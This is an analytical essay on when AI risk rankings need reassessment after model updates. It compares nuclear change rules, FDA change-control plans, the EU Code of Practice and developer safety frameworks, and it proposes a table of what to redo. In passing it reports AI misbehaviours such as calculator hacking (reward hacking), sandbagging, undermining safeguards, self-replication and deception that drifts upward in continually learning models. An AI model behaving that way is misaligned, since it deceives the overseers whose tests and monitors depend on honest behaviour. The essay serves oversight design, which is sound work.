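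An AI panel could borrow most of this, checking whether a known behaviour has become more frequent or more harmful, whether a new one has become possible, and whether the developer has changed its tests. The last check is easy to forget, but it matters because such changes can make results hard to compare. OpenAI couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with real use because it had changed its method in the meantime.

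The operator decides for itself whether a change meets the criteria, but it must write down its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. Much of that decision depends on what "minimal" means. For consequences such as radiation doses, NRC staff set the threshold at 10% of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory limit. The agency's advisers replied that the staff had not properly justified the 10%, and also raised the issue of how to manage incremental changes.

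Invented numbers show why increments matter. Suppose the calculated dose is 5 units and the limit is 25. One change may add 2 units, a tenth of the 20-unit gap. The operator compares the next change with the updated report, so that one may add 1.8 units, and so on. After seven such changes, less than half of the original gap is left, although each change was minimal. (A separate guideline value for each type of accident can stop this earlier.)

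### Getting approval for changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-based medical device seek approval for future changes along with the device itself by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The maker can then introduce each covered change without a new application, though some other changes still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

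For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in X-rays might plan to retrain it every three months on new images and release each new version only if it still finds 95% of the tumours in a fixed set. Retraining it to find broken bones would fall outside the plan.

An AI developer could write a similar plan for routine updates. The plan might let the old ranking stand if none of the six most common misbehaviours changes by more than a factor of 1.5 and open-ended testing finds nothing new. But this only works for changes that somebody can describe beforehand. The X-ray program has one job and a clear measure of success, whereas a new general-purpose model may acquire abilities and habits that nobody thought to include in the plan.

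### The European test for reusing an assessment

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced AI models should assess "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms specific to such models. Developers that sign the code must consider four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They carry out a full assessment before releasing a model, but can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

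The Code is most exact about models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, and starts by choosing a "safe reference model" that meets three conditions:

- It has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office (the EU body that oversees these models) has the report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication also qualifies.
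- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model is then similarly safe or safer if it meets three more:

- The developer can't reasonably foresee a materially different scenario in which the new model would cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to that risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
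- There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe it has increased.

A developer whose model passes does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

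Most new flagship models will not meet the rule's benchmark condition because they are more capable than their predecessors. The rule is therefore mainly useful for smaller, cheaper or lightly retrained models. It seems sensible about capabilities but is weaker on propensities, because the developer doesn't have to measure anything in particular, only to be unaware of any worrying difference. A retrained model with the same benchmark scores as the old one could pass even if it had a new habit like calculator hacking but with worse consequences, as long as nobody had noticed the habit. The Code makes this less likely by calling for open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours.

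The Code also lists reasons to reopen the assessment of a model already on the market, including further post-training, new tools, more computing power per answer, a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, and evidence that the original tests were unsound. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. A ranking panel would benefit from doing the same, because the assumptions behind a rank are easier to name when the panel assigns it than to reconstruct a year later.

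Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its signatories. The Act's own obligations are binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

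Martino Lena (*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026) objects that developers still partly set the criteria by which the Office judges them, including what counts as safe and when to stop testing. The test for similar models is open to the same objection. Its terms "material", "negligible" and "reasonably foresee" leave about as much room for interpretation as "minimal" does in the nuclear rule, and the Code has no equivalent of the 10% line.

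### How developers revise their own lists

Developers also have their own rules about when to reassess models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of all its released models, and it may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. A released model with the same capabilities but worse propensities wouldn't meet that condition, so its analysis could wait for the next scheduled report. For models that Anthropic uses only internally, a significantly greater risk triggers the analysis, and that risk could come from capabilities or propensities.

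The policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Not all of them changed what Anthropic looks for. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy set required safeguards for each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Its stated reason was that one company pausing alone might not make the world safer. In PIRT terms, a developer can change what it commits to do about a danger without changing the danger's rank.

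OpenAI has changed the list itself. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, introduced "research categories" for dangers that might be severe but did not yet meet the company's criteria for full tracking. These included sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and a model replicating itself. The burnup panel similarly marked some phenomena as important and poorly understood. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework to handle it through other policies.

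Persuasion has since returned as harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet Californian and European rules, and the European Code requires signatories to consider manipulation. The company therefore probably added it because of the law, rather than because of something it discovered about its models. A panel that uses developers' lists as evidence of how AI behaviour has changed should allow for changes made to meet legal requirements.

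A clearer case of new evidence came in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking, and that the framework itself needed revising. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would move the reassessment from the end of training to the middle. OpenAI conceded that matching the rigour of nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

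### A table of what to redo

The rules above mostly sort changes by how much they raise the risk, which a panel often can't know until it has done the work. The panel usually has a better idea of what kind of change the developer made, so the table below sorts by that instead. "Keep" means reusing the old entries, "spot-check" means retesting a few of the most doubtful, and "redo" means going through all of them again, starting from the old version.

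| Change | List of phenomena | Capability ranks | Propensity ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power, same recipe | Spot-check: Wang and colleagues expect more capable models to find new exploits, but this is only a hypothesis | Keep, except where the old model ranked low because it failed: strong models tend to be strong on most tests | Spot-check: larger models broke fewer rules in Nakao and Takemoto's tests, but there is no evidence on the order |
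| New training data | Spot-check: no direct evidence | Spot-check: no direct evidence, so start with subjects that the new data cover | Spot-check: the order of failures held up fairly well across small fine-tuning datasets, with no evidence at full scale |
| New post-training | Redo: calculator hacking appeared between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Spot-check: scores may have moved together less once reasoning models arrived, though Krakauer's sample was tiny | Redo: one training method reduced reward hacking and increased sycophancy |
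| New architecture | Redo: no evidence from AI, but reactor engineers do so for new hardware | Spot-check: no direct evidence | Redo: no direct evidence |
| New tools or agent software | Redo: in Wang and Huang's theory, possible faults grow with the square of the number of tools | Redo: a skill that was harmless without access may now matter, though nobody has measured how ranks change | Spot-check: Parikh found hints that software matters, but the choice of model mattered more |

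These marks are judgements, and several have little evidence behind them. Developers usually change several things at once, so it is hard to attribute an effect to the change in any one row. For example, new rewards in post-training are a plausible source of calculator hacking, but OpenAI may have changed other things between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The marks for a new architecture are the least certain. They are strict because a mistake about an unfamiliar design could have serious consequences, not because anyone has seen a new architecture change how a model's behaviours rank.

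The propensity ranks are worth redoing after new post-training, even though the order of ChatGPT's misbehaviours carried over well. The old order is a good first guess, but it comes from one series of models, mostly in ordinary chat, and a different training method could change it. Measuring the rates again is also one of the less demanding jobs in the table.

When several rows apply, the panel should take the strictest mark in each column. For a new generation with new data, post-training and architecture, the panel would redo the list and the propensity ranks and spot-check the capability ranks. The table therefore saves the least work on the largest changes and more on the smaller, more frequent updates between them.

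The table leaves out the scenario, the safety criterion and the harm that each behaviour would do, because these parts of a ranking describe the setting and not the model. A new model mostly doesn't change them, but new tools may. Suppose the developer of the coding agent from the earlier sketch updates its post-training in March, and in April the company lets the agent send emails. In March the panel would measure the rates again and look for new behaviours, but it could keep its estimates of harm. In April the model is the same, but an invented fact that used to spoil a repair could now reach a customer, so the panel has to reconsider the harms and the list of behaviours.

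Developers may neglect this last kind of change. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that tests of biological risk have focused on standard public releases. Other settings, such as programmes that give trusted users special access, get less consistent attention even though they can materially change the risk.

A panel can use the table only if it knows what the developer changed, and outsiders often don't. The AI Office is in a better position, because the Code requires signatories to tell it how a model's architecture, training method and data differ from those of their other models. Signatories must also describe how the versions planned for the next six months may differ in capabilities and propensities, so the Office could start on the next ranking before the next model exists.

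### What cheap tests leave out

Parikh's conversational tests cost only a few dollars per model, so a panel could run them on every release. More thorough testing takes longer, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most combinations of risk and method. A developer that releases a model every two or three months would therefore spend a large part of the time between releases on testing.

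Neither kind of test can measure how much harm a behaviour would do. A test can show how often a model deletes data, but someone who knows the company has to judge whether a deletion would waste an afternoon or ruin the business. As the earlier example of expected harm showed, these judgements can affect the ranking more than the rates do. An estimate of harm that is wrong by a factor of ten would usually distort the ranking more than a new model would. But a careful estimate can last for several generations, so the panel doesn't have to redo it for each one.

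Tests also cover only behaviours that somebody has thought of. A thousand questions about sycophancy would not have revealed calculator hacking. Open-ended testing is better at finding new behaviours, though nobody knows how often OpenAI's automated auditor would miss one.

Experts may not be good at this. Nobody has shown that a panel would have predicted calculator hacking, and the L-Reactor's experts disagreed widely about flashing even though they had the physics to work from. The argument for using experts is only that somebody has to set the harms and decide what to look for, and if no panel does so openly, the people who write the tests will do it by default.

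Under the Code, developers run lighter tests at trigger points they set in advance, and move to a fuller assessment if the results warrant it. This approach would also suit a ranking. Tests could run on every release, and a panel would meet when they showed something unfamiliar, when a rate changed enough to alter a rank, or when the agent got new tools.

### Models that keep learning after release

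The table depends on models changing at identifiable moments. A model that kept learning from its users would change slightly every day, but perhaps never enough in one day to count as "material". The Code's requirement to finish a new assessment before releasing a deliberate change would also be hard to apply, because it isn't obvious whether each day's learning is a deliberate change or the developer made only one, when it switched the learning on.

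Comparing such a model with the previous week's version would miss a slow drift. Suppose its tendency to deceive rises by 1 percentage point a week, and the test, like some of Kaplan's, can reliably detect only changes of about 6.5 points or more. Each weekly comparison would probably look like noise, but a comparison with a frozen copy from the day of release would begin to show the drift after about seven weeks. The developer should therefore keep that copy instead of replacing it with each update. Otherwise, the developer will have the reactor operator's problem of many small changes that each look acceptable.

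The developer could also collect what the model learns and release it in batches, for example once a month. The model would adapt more slowly, but testers could examine each new version before anybody used it. The FDA's change control plans would fit this case, and Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024) suggests that they may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. A plan for a learning model could specify what it may learn from, which tests it must keep passing, and which results would lead the developer to stop the learning and go back to the frozen copy. The panel would then review the ranking on fixed dates, since nothing would mark the start of a new generation.

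This is harder if each customer's copy learns separately. A developer with a thousand business customers would then have a thousand slightly different models, and an accountant's copy might pick up different habits from a programmer's. The panel could test a sample of copies and rank by both the worst copy and the average, but it could easily miss a rare fault in one copy.

To catch that, the developer would have to monitor every copy in use, which takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring, which checks models' internal activity and tool use during training and testing, takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. The developer also has to have some idea of what to look for, and so needs a list of phenomena from the beginning, even for a model that never stops changing.
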